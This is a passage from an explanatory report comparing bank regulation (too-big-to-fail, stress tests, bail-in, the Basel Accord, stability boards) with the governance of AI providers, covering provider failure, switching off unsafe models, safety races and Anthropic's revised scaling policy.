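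Officials explained that AIG could offer its insurance businesses as collateral and that Lehman had nothing comparable. The economist Laurence Ball has argued that Lehman had enough collateral. Either way, lenders could not have predicted from any published rule which of the two the government would save. In the panic that followed, governments in the United States and Europe supported most of their large banks, which gave lenders more reason to expect a rescue next time.

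### What an expected rescue is worth

Lenders charge a bank for the risk that it will not repay them. Let d be the chance that the bank defaults in a given year, l the share of their money that lenders would then lose, and q the chance that the government would repay them instead. The extra interest they need is roughly

s = d × l × (1 − q)

Suppose d is 1% and l is 40%. If lenders expect no rescue, the bank pays 0.4% extra. If they think a rescue is 75% likely, it pays 0.1%. On debts of 200 billion euros, the difference is 600 million euros a year.

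Now the bank considers a riskier strategy that would earn another 500 million a year but double its chance of default. Without the prospect of a rescue, its interest bill would rise by 800 million, so the strategy would lose money. With that prospect, the bill would rise by only 200 million, and the strategy would be profitable.

Nobody can observe this discount directly, because large banks also borrow cheaply for other reasons, such as having bonds that are easy to resell. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) estimated it in several ways. It compared systemically important banks with other firms, looking at what they paid on their bonds and what investors paid to insure those bonds against default. It also compared the actual price of this insurance with the price implied by the bank's shares, since a rescue may protect lenders without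 protecting shareholders. Another method compared share returns at systemically important banks with those at other banks.

Most estimates of the subsidy peaked in the 2008 crisis and fell after 2012, as the reforms took effect, but not significantly below their pre-crisis level. Earlier studies put the fall from the peak at between 9 and 350 basis points. In the comparison of share returns, the subsidy was 50 to 250 basis points before the pandemic and rose by another 50 to 80 between March and August 2020. Because these figures are based on share returns, they do not translate directly into interest saved. A comparison of bonds issued by EU banks found no advantage for the important banks, even before the crisis.

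The advantage tended to be larger where the banking sector was large and where the government had less debt. Lenders seem to consider both whether a government would want to rescue a bank and whether it could afford to. The evaluation concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard, but it could not attribute the whole fall in the subsidy to them, because interest rates and other rules had changed in the same years.

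One response, *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis: Too-big-to-fail is still with us*, objects that the evaluation treated capital mainly as a way to prevent bankruptcy and discourage risk. Ample capital also means that a bank does not have to sell assets in a hurry after a loss, which protects other banks from falling prices.

### Two stress tests

In a stress test, supervisors start from a bank's capital, add the profits it would earn in a bad scenario, subtract its losses and divide the result by its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has capital of 40 billion euros and risk-weighted assets of 400 billion. In the scenario it earns 12 billion and loses 36 billion, which leaves 16 billion, or 4%. If the pass mark is 6%, it needs another 8 billion. But if 10 billion of those losses are on government bonds and the supervisor leaves them out, the bank has 26 billion left, or 6.5%, and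 passes.

In early 2009 investors did not know which American banks were solvent. Supervisors led by the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of US banking assets. In May they published each bank's estimated losses by type of loan, so outsiders could compare the figures with their own. Ten banks were short of capital by a total of about $75 billion. They had six months to raise it, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors. Nine managed without new public money, but the finance company GMAC needed more from the Treasury.

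The European Banking Authority tested 90 banks in July 2011 and found only eight short of capital, by a total of 2.5 billion euros. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed easily. Its capital ratio in the test's adverse scenario was 10.4%, and the pass mark was 5%. In October it could no longer fund itself, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it.

Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and the test did not examine whether banks could replace such borrowing if lenders refused to renew it. Banks also did not have to value most of their government bonds at market prices, although investors already expected Greece to default. The Authority published each bank's holdings of these bonds, which let analysts run harsher tests. When the Authority applied market prices and a higher pass mark that December, the shortfall was about 115 billion euros.

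The American test was credible largely because supervisors found a large problem and had the money to deal with it. Europe had no common fund, and some governments were in trouble themselves. Announcing a large shortfall without a way to fill it can start a run, so a supervisor without funds has a reason to choose a mild scenario.

Two tests in two economies are weak evidence for any single explanation, and the Federal Reserve was supporting American markets in many other ways in 2009. The American promise also had a drawback, because lenders learned from it that the government would let none of the 19 banks fail.

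### Living wills and bail-in debt

A living will is a plan for winding up a bank without stopping its critical services, such as payments. In the United States the largest banks write their own, and in the EU the resolution authorities write them. The plan identifies which services must continue, which legal entity provides them, and which staff, contracts and computer systems they need. This takes a lot of work because large banks are complex. The Financial Stability Board found that the average bank on the global list had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions.

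The largest banks must also issue bail-in debt, which a resolution authority can write off or turn into shares. The international standard requires capital and bail-in debt to total at least 18% of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank with risk-weighted assets of 400 billion euros has 40 billion in capital and 32 billion in bail-in debt, and then loses 50 billion. The loss wipes out the shareholders' capital and 10 billion of the debt. The authority turns the remaining 22 billion of debt into shares, so the former lenders now own a bank with capital equal to 5.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Depositors can still use their accounts, and taxpayers pay nothing.

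In many banking groups, a parent company issues this debt and its subsidiaries serve customers. If investors believed governments would always rescue the whole group, they would see little difference between lending to the parent and lending to a subsidiary. Since 2014, insurance against a parent's default has become more expensive relative to insurance against a subsidiary's, which suggests that investors have begun to take bail-in seriously. There was less evidence from actual failures. In 2017, European authorities wiped out the shareholders and junior lenders of Spain's Banco Popular and sold the bank overnight to Santander for one euro, but Italy and Germany used public money to support other banks in the same decade.

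### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, was not on the list of global banks. American regulators had exempted banks of its size from many of the stricter rules, and it did not have to issue bail-in debt. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The worst scenarios in the Federal Reserve's stress tests in those years assumed falling rates, so even a bank that took the tests could have passed while carrying this risk.

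On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), and they asked for about $100 billion more the next day. SVB tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve, but it had not tested its borrowing arrangements and could not move its collateral there in time. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

More than 90% of SVB's deposits exceeded the insured limit of $250,000. By law, the FDIC must normally resolve a bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which would have left those depositors with losses. An exception applies if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President and on the recommendation of the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, finds that following this rule would seriously harm the financial system. On Sunday 12 March, officials used the exception for SVB and for Signature Bank in New York. All depositors got their money, but shareholders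 and many bondholders lost theirs. The FDIC later charged banks, mainly the larger ones, about $16 billion to cover the extra cost.

Credit Suisse is the more direct test of the reforms, because it had been on the global list from the start and had both a resolution plan and tens of billions of francs in bail-in debt. When its customers fled that same month, Swiss authorities arranged a sale to UBS instead of using the plan. The sale, agreed on 19 March for 3 billion francs, came with very large emergency loans and a state guarantee against part of UBS's losses. The regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of one kind of bond but left the rest of the bail-in debt alone, and shareholders still received the purchase price. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal.

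The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board reviewed the case later that year and judged that resolution would have been feasible. If that is right, authorities can have a workable plan and still be afraid to use it for the first time in a panic. The reforms did help, since investors bore far more of the losses than in most of the 2008 rescues. But SVB turned out to be critical without being on any list of critical banks, and UBS, which was already on the list, became much larger.

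### Three ways to lose an AI provider

An AI provider can go bankrupt, its service can break down, or an authority can order it to withdraw a model found to be unsafe. Customers lose the model in all three cases, but they need different things in each.

| | Bankruptcy | Outage | Forced withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model still work? | Yes | Yes, after repairs | Yes, but using it is dangerous |
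| Who could keep it running? | An administrator or a buyer | The provider | Nobody, if the order is to work |
| What do customers need? | Time to move | A backup for hours or days | A different model for good |
| Closest tool in finance | Resolution plan | Tests of technical recovery | None that fits well |

Bankruptcy is the kind of provider failure most like a bank failure, and a living will for an AI provider would cover similar things to a bank's: which legal entity owns the model's weights, which staff can run the model and who supplies the computers. Bail-in debt would help less, because turning debt into shares removes interest payments but brings in no cash, and a provider needs cash for chips and electricity every day. Suppose a provider spends 2 billion euros a month and takes in 1.2 billion. Keeping it open for six months while customers move to other providers would cost 4.8 billion,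 which somebody has to set aside beforehand. A provider whose model earns more than it costs to run would need much less, because an administrator could stop training new models and keep selling the old one.

Financial supervisors are familiar with outages. Suppliers and other third parties cause a third of the technology failures reported in EU finance, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (Hodge, 2026) describes guidance for large banks that covers both an outage at an important provider and a supplier that can no longer deliver.

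The forced withdrawal of an unsafe model has no good equivalent in banking. A buyer can take over a failed bank's loans at a lower price, but a change of owner does not make an unsafe model safe. Every customer has to stop using it at once, including those who have noticed nothing wrong. Withdrawal also does not undo harm already done. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that no amount of monitoring can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. This result depends on the assumption that no reviewer can intercept the harmful action in time. Monitoring is worth more where a person can still stop a payment before it leaves the bank.

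### The EU and UK regimes for suppliers

Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Cecchetti and colleagues point out that financial supervisors have no general authority over the companies that develop it. The EU and the United Kingdom have begun to close part of this gap by supervising technology suppliers directly.

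The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. The three EU supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, collected these registers and used them to identify the critical suppliers. According to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system and how hard it would be to replace, and heard its objections before deciding.

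On 18 November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 companies as critical technology providers to the finance industry. The list includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it.

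An EU overseer can demand information from these companies, inspect them and make recommendations. It can fine a company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but not one that rejects a recommendation. If a company does reject one, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service. Some risk managers doubt that the EU can make foreign technology companies comply, according to WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. The authorities had taken no enforcement action against any designated supplier as of July 2026, according to PwC Legal (2026). Nobody therefore knows whether they would use these powers against a company that hundreds of banks depend on.

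The British regime took longer. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring the risk since 2017 and concluded in 2021 that direct oversight was needed, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). Parliament passed the law in 2023. The four companies designated in July 2026 belong to the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that more companies may be designated and that the law does not limit how many.

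British regulators can make and enforce rules for these suppliers. The suppliers have to test how they would cope with severe disruption, report major incidents, and plan how to end a service or transfer it to someone else in an orderly way. This plan is the closest either regime comes to a living will, though it covers a service and not the supplier's debts. The FCA adds that designation is different from authorisation, the licence a bank needs. That distinction could matter if customers or lenders took designation as a sign that the state backed a company.

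At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the EU's criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that there is no timetable and that AI companies have shown interest in joining the framework. It adds that dependence on these developers can be hard to find, because a bank may get a model through another software company and have no contract with the model's developer.

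Until then, supervisors have to work mainly through the banks. On 31 July 2026 the EU authorities told financial firms how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. According to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), banks are likely to pass these demands on to AI companies in their contracts. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but this seems less likely for one of the forty lenders.

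### The dispute over OpenAI's financing

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Such a backstop is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. She soon withdrew the remark and wrote that the company was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. Tangermann's *No Bailouts* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks then ruled out any federal bailout for AI, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that officials said the idea was not under consideration.

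OpenAI had asked for a different kind of help. *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported that the company had proposed, in a policy submission, that AI data centres should qualify for US manufacturing incentives. Such an incentive makes a data centre cheaper to build whether or not the company later succeeds. A guarantee costs taxpayers nothing unless the project fails, but then it may cost them a great deal. The submission therefore does not contradict Altman's denial, although the public would bear part of the cost with either kind of help.

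Senator Elizabeth Warren was not satisfied and wrote on 18 November to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, to ask about any plans to support AI companies with public money (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In the letter, which the committee also published, she argued that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until the government had no choice but to pay.

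Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, saw no parallel with banks, arguing that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in the industry. Sacks similarly said that other companies would take the place of one that failed.

Sacks's argument covers both investors and customers, but it is stronger for investors. If a provider goes bankrupt, an administrator can keep the model running while shareholders and lenders lose everything, so a government that has planned for this does not need to repay them. For customers, the argument holds only if they can move to another provider before the loss of service does serious damage. The lack of substitutes, as well as Continental's debts, made its rescue attractive in 1984, because nobody had a way to keep other banks' deposits available while Continental went through bankruptcy.

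Lenders may still expect a rescue after officials rule one out. Lehman's lenders expected a rescue that did not come, and AIG received one a day after the government refused Lehman. A promise not to rescue an AI company is more credible if the government can show how the company's customers would manage without it. DORA would help with that if it were extended to AI developers, but its overseers would examine whether a service keeps running, not whether the company can pay its debts. Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest "skin in the game" requirements, which would make AI providers and users bear a suitable share of the risk.

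### Stress tests for AI

In a January 2026 report, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) notes that the report also recommended that ministers designate AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. By early December, no central bank appeared to have published the results of a test in which a widely shared AI model fails.

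The closest precedent is from 2024, when the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover if a cyberattack got past their defences and damaged the databases of their main systems. It also had 28 of them carry out an actual recovery exercise. A supervisor could test banks' readiness for an AI outage in the same way, by having a sample of them work for a day without a model.

A faulty model calls for a different scenario, because it keeps running. Suppose the model used by the forty lenders estimates that 3% of borrowers will default, but 6% do. If lenders lose half of each loan that defaults, a lender with 2 billion euros of these loans loses 60 million instead of the predicted 30 million. A supervisor can add up the extra losses across all forty lenders and see how many would run short of capital, much as in an ordinary test.

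The scenario would need numbers that nobody has yet. The 2011 European test also suggests that it is dangerous to start with too mild a scenario. If supervisors test only an outage of a few hours, most banks may pass, and their customers may conclude that the banks could manage without the model permanently.

The American test worked partly because the Treasury could fill the capital shortfalls it revealed. Capital would cover lenders' losses from a faulty AI model, but it would not replace a model that was no longer available. A supervisor that finds a bank cannot work without its model therefore needs to require something else, most obviously a substitute.

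### When a model is too costly to switch off

Suppose researchers discover a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use for payments, customer service and fraud checks. There is a 5% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw before the provider can repair it. If they did, the damage would be 20 billion euros, so the expected damage is 1 billion. Switching the model off would cost its customers 50 million euros a day for the 90 days they need to replace it, or 4.5 billion in total. A regulator who compares the expected damage with the cost of switching the model off would therefore leave it running, even though it is dangerous.

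More generally, switching off is worthwhile only if

p > cT / H

where p is the probability of harm, c is the daily cost of doing without the model, T is the number of days customers need to replace it, and H is the damage if the harm occurs. With these numbers the regulator should act only if the probability exceeds 22.5%. If customers could move to a substitute in five days, switching off would cost 250 million, and it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1.25%.

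Customers' inability to do without the provider thus gives it a kind of protection. Lenders are less careful about a bank's risks when they expect a rescue. A developer could likewise become less careful if it expects a regulator to hesitate, since it has less reason to look for flaws that nobody could act on without too much disruption. This can happen even if the regulator is neither weak nor corrupt. Each customer that relies more heavily on the model without keeping an alternative raises c or T a little.

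A regulator could move customers off the model gradually while it keeps running. This is sensible if the harm builds up slowly, as with a small bias in loan decisions, but if attackers already know about a flaw, it gives them weeks to exploit it. A regulator could also ban only the most dangerous uses. This helps only if customers can turn off one use without losing the others, which they should check before an emergency.

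An untested substitute can fail when it is needed, as SVB's arrangements for borrowing from the Federal Reserve did. A company would have to run its real work on the alternative regularly, perhaps for one day every quarter, and record how long the switch took and what went wrong. The alternative also must not share the original model's flaw. Two models from one developer may share it, and models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

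The remaining providers also have limited capacity. Suppose one provider handles 60% of all work and two others handle 20% each, and each of the two could handle a quarter more than it does now. If the largest failed, they could take on only one-sixth of its work. Regulators and customers would have to decide in advance which work moves first, as a bank's living will separates payments from services that can wait. Hospitals and payment systems might come before marketing. Companies with less urgent work would need a way to manage without AI for a while, such as keeping staff who still know how to do the job.

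All this costs money, and much of the benefit goes to others. A lender that keeps a second model ready makes it easier for a regulator to withdraw the first, which protects every other user and the public. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for attacks that spread between firms, where each firm spends too little on prevention because it ignores the harm its infection would do to the rest. Voluntary advice is therefore unlikely to produce enough tested substitutes. Financial supervisors can already require banks to have exit plans for critical services, and they could ask for proof that the plans work. Other authorities would have to impose a similar duty on companies outside finance, such as hospitals and power suppliers.

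## Getting competing firms and states to accept the same limits

Competing firms also have reason to spend too little on safety. A bank with less capital can lend more cheaply than its rivals, and an AI developer that tests less can release its models sooner. Bank regulators have tried since the 1970s to stop firms and countries from winning business this way. This is the part of financial history closest to structural risk from AI, because in both cases the danger comes from competition and one firm's restraint does little to reduce it.

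### What each competitor gains by being laxer

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete in a market that yields 24 million euros of profit a year. If both keep the same safety margin, each earns 12 million. If only one cuts its margin, it releases its models sooner and earns 18 million, leaving 6 million for the other. But each cut also makes a serious accident more likely, which costs each developer an expected 4 million a year in lawsuits and lost customers. The table shows what A and B earn, in that order, after these losses.

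| | B is careful | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 12, 12 | 2, 14 |
| A is lax | 14, 2 | 4, 4 |

A earns 2 million more by being lax, whatever B does. Laxness brings A 6 million in extra business, and A bears only 4 million of the cost of the added danger. B bears another 4 million, but A has no reason to count that. B reasons in the same way, so both are lax and each earns 4 million. Each would have earned 12 million if neither had been lax. The table leaves out any harm to the public.

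A penalty of more than 2 million for being lax would make both developers careful. But if inspectors catch only a quarter of lax developers, the penalty has to be more than 8 million. A regulator that cannot measure safety margins well therefore needs much larger penalties.

The developers might also stay careful without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each promises to be careful until the other cheats, and to be lax from then on. Cheating then brings in 2 million once and costs 8 million in every later year, so it pays only if a developer values next year's money at less than a fifth of this year's. The bargain fails if the developers cannot see each other's safety margins. It also fails if one of them believes that whoever builds a certain model first will win for good, because that developer then expects no later losses from cheating.

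### The Basel Accord of 1988

Countries setting capital rules for their banks were in much the same position as these developers. Central bankers and regulators from the G10, a group of rich industrial countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974 (Rodríguez, 2002, *International Banking Regulation*). The Committee had no common capital standard for its first thirteen years, and during that time the capital of the largest American banks fell to roughly 4% of their assets.

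In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American countries soon followed. The nine largest American banks had lent the region more than one and a half times their own capital. The US administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many members of Congress saw this as a rescue of the banks. Congress approved the money in 1983, together with a law requiring regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks and to press other countries to strengthen theirs.

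American banks complained that they would lose business if they had to hold more capital, because foreign banks, especially Japanese ones, held much less. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 15% and depositors 6%. A bank that funds a $100 million loan with $6 million of capital and $94 million of deposits pays them $6.54 million a year. A bank with $3 million of capital pays $6.27 million, so it can charge the borrower $270,000 a year less. During the 1980s Japanese banks came to make more than a third of all international loans, although Japan's high savings were part of the reason.

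In January 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom announced a joint capital standard and raised the prospect of applying it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan joined the negotiations that year. The Committee published a draft in December, and the G10's central bank governors approved the Basel Accord in July 1988. It required banks that operated internationally to meet this condition by the end of 1992:

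capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

At least half of the capital had to be shareholders' money and published reserves. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. Much of this capital disappeared when share prices in Tokyo collapsed after 1989.

### A shared problem or an advantage for strong states

*Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) describes how new financial instruments had made national rules largely ineffective for monitoring global banks. Growing knowledge of the risks led governments to negotiate. Each regulator wanted its banks to be safe but also able to compete abroad. The payoff table applies here too, with countries in place of developers, and a common minimum standard allows all of them to reach the better result.

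Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that the accord came from domestic politics. American politicians had to satisfy both voters who wanted stricter banking rules and banks that feared foreign competition. An international standard helped with both groups because foreign banks would bear part of the cost. They argue that other governments agreed only after the United States used its power in financial markets to remove the option of keeping the old rules.

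Suppose Japan's banks earn 10 billion dollars a year under the old rules. They would earn 7 billion under a common minimum and 4 billion if they lost access to New York and London. Japan will refuse the minimum as long as it can keep the old rules without losing that access. Once refusing means losing access, Japan will accept, even though its banks will earn less than they did under the old rules.

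The timing supports Oatley and Nabors's account of how the agreement came about, since years of discussion produced a standard only after the American and British announcement. But it does not prove that the other countries gained nothing. Japanese taxpayers, for example, also stood to lose if a bank with little capital failed.

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked in 2000 whether governments had needed international rules at all. A government that insures deposits has good reason to require its own banks to hold capital, whatever other countries do. It needs foreign governments to do the same only if foreign competition makes its own rules too hard to keep, or if bank failures abroad can harm its economy. Both conditions were becoming more likely. Feldberg (1990), in *Competitive equality and supervisory convenience*, judged that barriers to competition between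 banks in different places were falling irreversibly.

### How lending escaped the rules

Rodríguez reported that more than 100 countries had adopted the 1988 Basel accord by 2002, although the Basel Committee wrote it for banks in about a dozen. Capital rose at first. A working group of the committee found that the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at large G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But a bank could also raise this ratio by choosing assets with low risk weights.

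| Asset worth 100 million euros | Weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in rich countries | 20% | 1.6 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 4 million |
| Loans to companies | 100% | 8 million |

The weights were crude because they required as much capital for a loan to the safest company in the country as for a loan to the riskiest. A bank could therefore earn more by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital. Rodríguez's paper described broad agreement that the weights had made the financial system less stable. He wrote for the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, but events in the years before 2008 supported his point about the weights.

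From 2002, American capital rules gave many mortgage securities with top credit ratings a risk weight of 20%. A bank could sell $100 million of home loans, buy securities backed by similar loans, and cut its required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million, even though it still depended on house prices. European banks bought guarantees from AIG to reduce their required capital too. At the end of 2007, $379 billion of AIG's guarantees served mainly this purpose.

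Banks also set up separate companies that borrowed for a few weeks or months and bought long-term securities. Often the bank promised to lend to the company if other lenders stopped. Banks didn't have to hold capital against a promise that lasted less than a year, so they made these promises for 364 days and then renewed them. Citigroup ran seven similar companies, and in December 2007 it took $49 billion of their assets onto its own books when their lenders stopped renewing loans.

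Other business moved to firms that the accord did not cover. Money market funds took savings that people might once have deposited in banks, and investment banks and finance companies borrowed from the funds. By 2007, these firms in the United States rivalled the banks in size. They had no deposit insurance and normally could not borrow from the Federal Reserve, so they were exposed to runs much as banks had been in the 1930s.

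Strict rules for some firms and weak rules for others can move a risk without reducing it. Common minimums are still worth having, because competition would have kept pushing capital down without them. But regulators have to watch what happens just outside the rules and change the measure when firms learn to exploit it.

### Boards that can warn but not give orders

The G20, which includes China, India and Brazil as well as the rich countries, founded the Financial Stability Board in April 2009. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. They agree on standards and review one another's progress, but the Board's charter creates no legal obligations. For example, the Board publishes a list of global banks but relies on national authorities to impose the capital surcharges. Its influence comes mostly from its members' powers at home and their reluctance to see their countries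 listed as falling short.

The European Systemic Risk Board has a little more leverage. If an authority does not follow a recommendation and cannot justify this, the Board can inform EU governments and publish its view. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. Three years later it judged that six of them had not done enough and sent them formal recommendations, but it could not order them to limit mortgages.

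The bias towards inaction is strongest in good times, when action would help most. The Federal Reserve, for instance, could have raised its countercyclical buffer but left it at zero throughout the 2010s. The Bank of England has tried to reduce this bias by aiming for a buffer of 2% in ordinary years, so that officials need not prove a boom is under way before requiring one.

Regulators also designed this buffer so that banks don't gain by being based in a laxer country. If Norway sets a buffer of 2.5%, foreign banks must hold the same percentage against their loans in Norway, up to a limit set by international rules. A bank from a country with no buffer then has no advantage when it lends to a Norwegian shipyard.

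### A stability board for AI

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed similar institutions for AI. They called the approach "technoprudential", after macroprudential regulation. Eurasia Group, Bremmer's consultancy, says the approach aims to find and reduce systemic risks to global stability before they occur, without stifling innovation. The group's proposals include a scientific panel like the one on climate change and a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. National regulators would use the board to prepare for AI crises and respond to them together.

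GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* gives the main argument for the comparison. The United States, China and Europe have many conflicts, but they cooperate in the Financial Stability Board and similar bodies because a collapse of global finance would seriously harm all of them.

Governments are less sure that they want the same thing in AI than in finance. A banking collapse in one large country usually harms the others, whereas some officials think their country would gain from winning an AI race. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) contrasts AI with climate change, where there is one overriding objective, to lower emissions. The members of a stability board for AI would first have to agree on what it should keep stable.

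A similar board for AI would also have less authority to draw on. The Financial Stability Board can work without legal powers because its members already supervise banks, but few countries have an authority with comparable powers over AI developers. Technology companies might fill some of the gap, but they would then help write their own rules. *The AI power paradox* belongs to a debate about a "technopolar" order, in which such companies have powers once reserved for states. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) describes how states have responded by trying to regain control over data and technology. Governments doing this may not want to hand influence to a board "above" geopolitics.

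The plan's scientific panel now has a counterpart in the United Nations scientific panel on AI, but the stability board has none. Such a board could administer Mehta's safety requirements, which tighten when capabilities rise fastest, but he designed them for American agencies.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability with safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether this commitment applied even if competitors carried on. The policy's first version allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly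 that a catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive similarly told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

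In its post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available before the results.
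- Governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground at the US federal level.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds nonbinding public goals for safety, which the company will grade itself on, and risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review.

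The decision fits the payoff table, where a developer that expects its rival to be lax loses by being careful. But Anthropic made the stronger claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In the table, one developer's care always reduces the danger. A lone pause would increase the danger only if the other developers took more risk or gained enough influence to outweigh the pause's benefit. Anthropic gave no estimate of these effects.

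Anthropic also had an interest in describing its choice as forced, and only part of its explanation concerns competition. Two other facts suggest that competition does not always lower standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first one, so a company can sometimes raise its rivals' standards. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. The case is good evidence that one leading company found an open-ended promise to pause too burdensome, even with exceptions, but weak evidence about shorter or less burdensome forms of restraint.

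Anthropic has since sought limits that would bind its competitors too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability. Amodei (2026) blamed commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". A sequel in November proposed principles for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessment, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models.

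Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. American banks likewise stood to gain when they wanted foreign rivals to hold more capital, though they also had a public-interest argument for it. A common limit can still be worth accepting when the leader benefits from it, but that benefit is a good reason for someone else to set the level.

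### What could take the place of the capital ratio

The Basel Accord depended on a number that every supervisor could calculate from a bank's accounts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a possible equivalent in November 2026. He suggested that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

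Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into an assistant. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens in the text, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Better predictions give a lower loss, so a limit would forbid training a model to a loss below a certain figure. Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

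Other companies cannot simply use the same figure, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,400, but one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, the losses per token are 1.08 and 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for testing every developer (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

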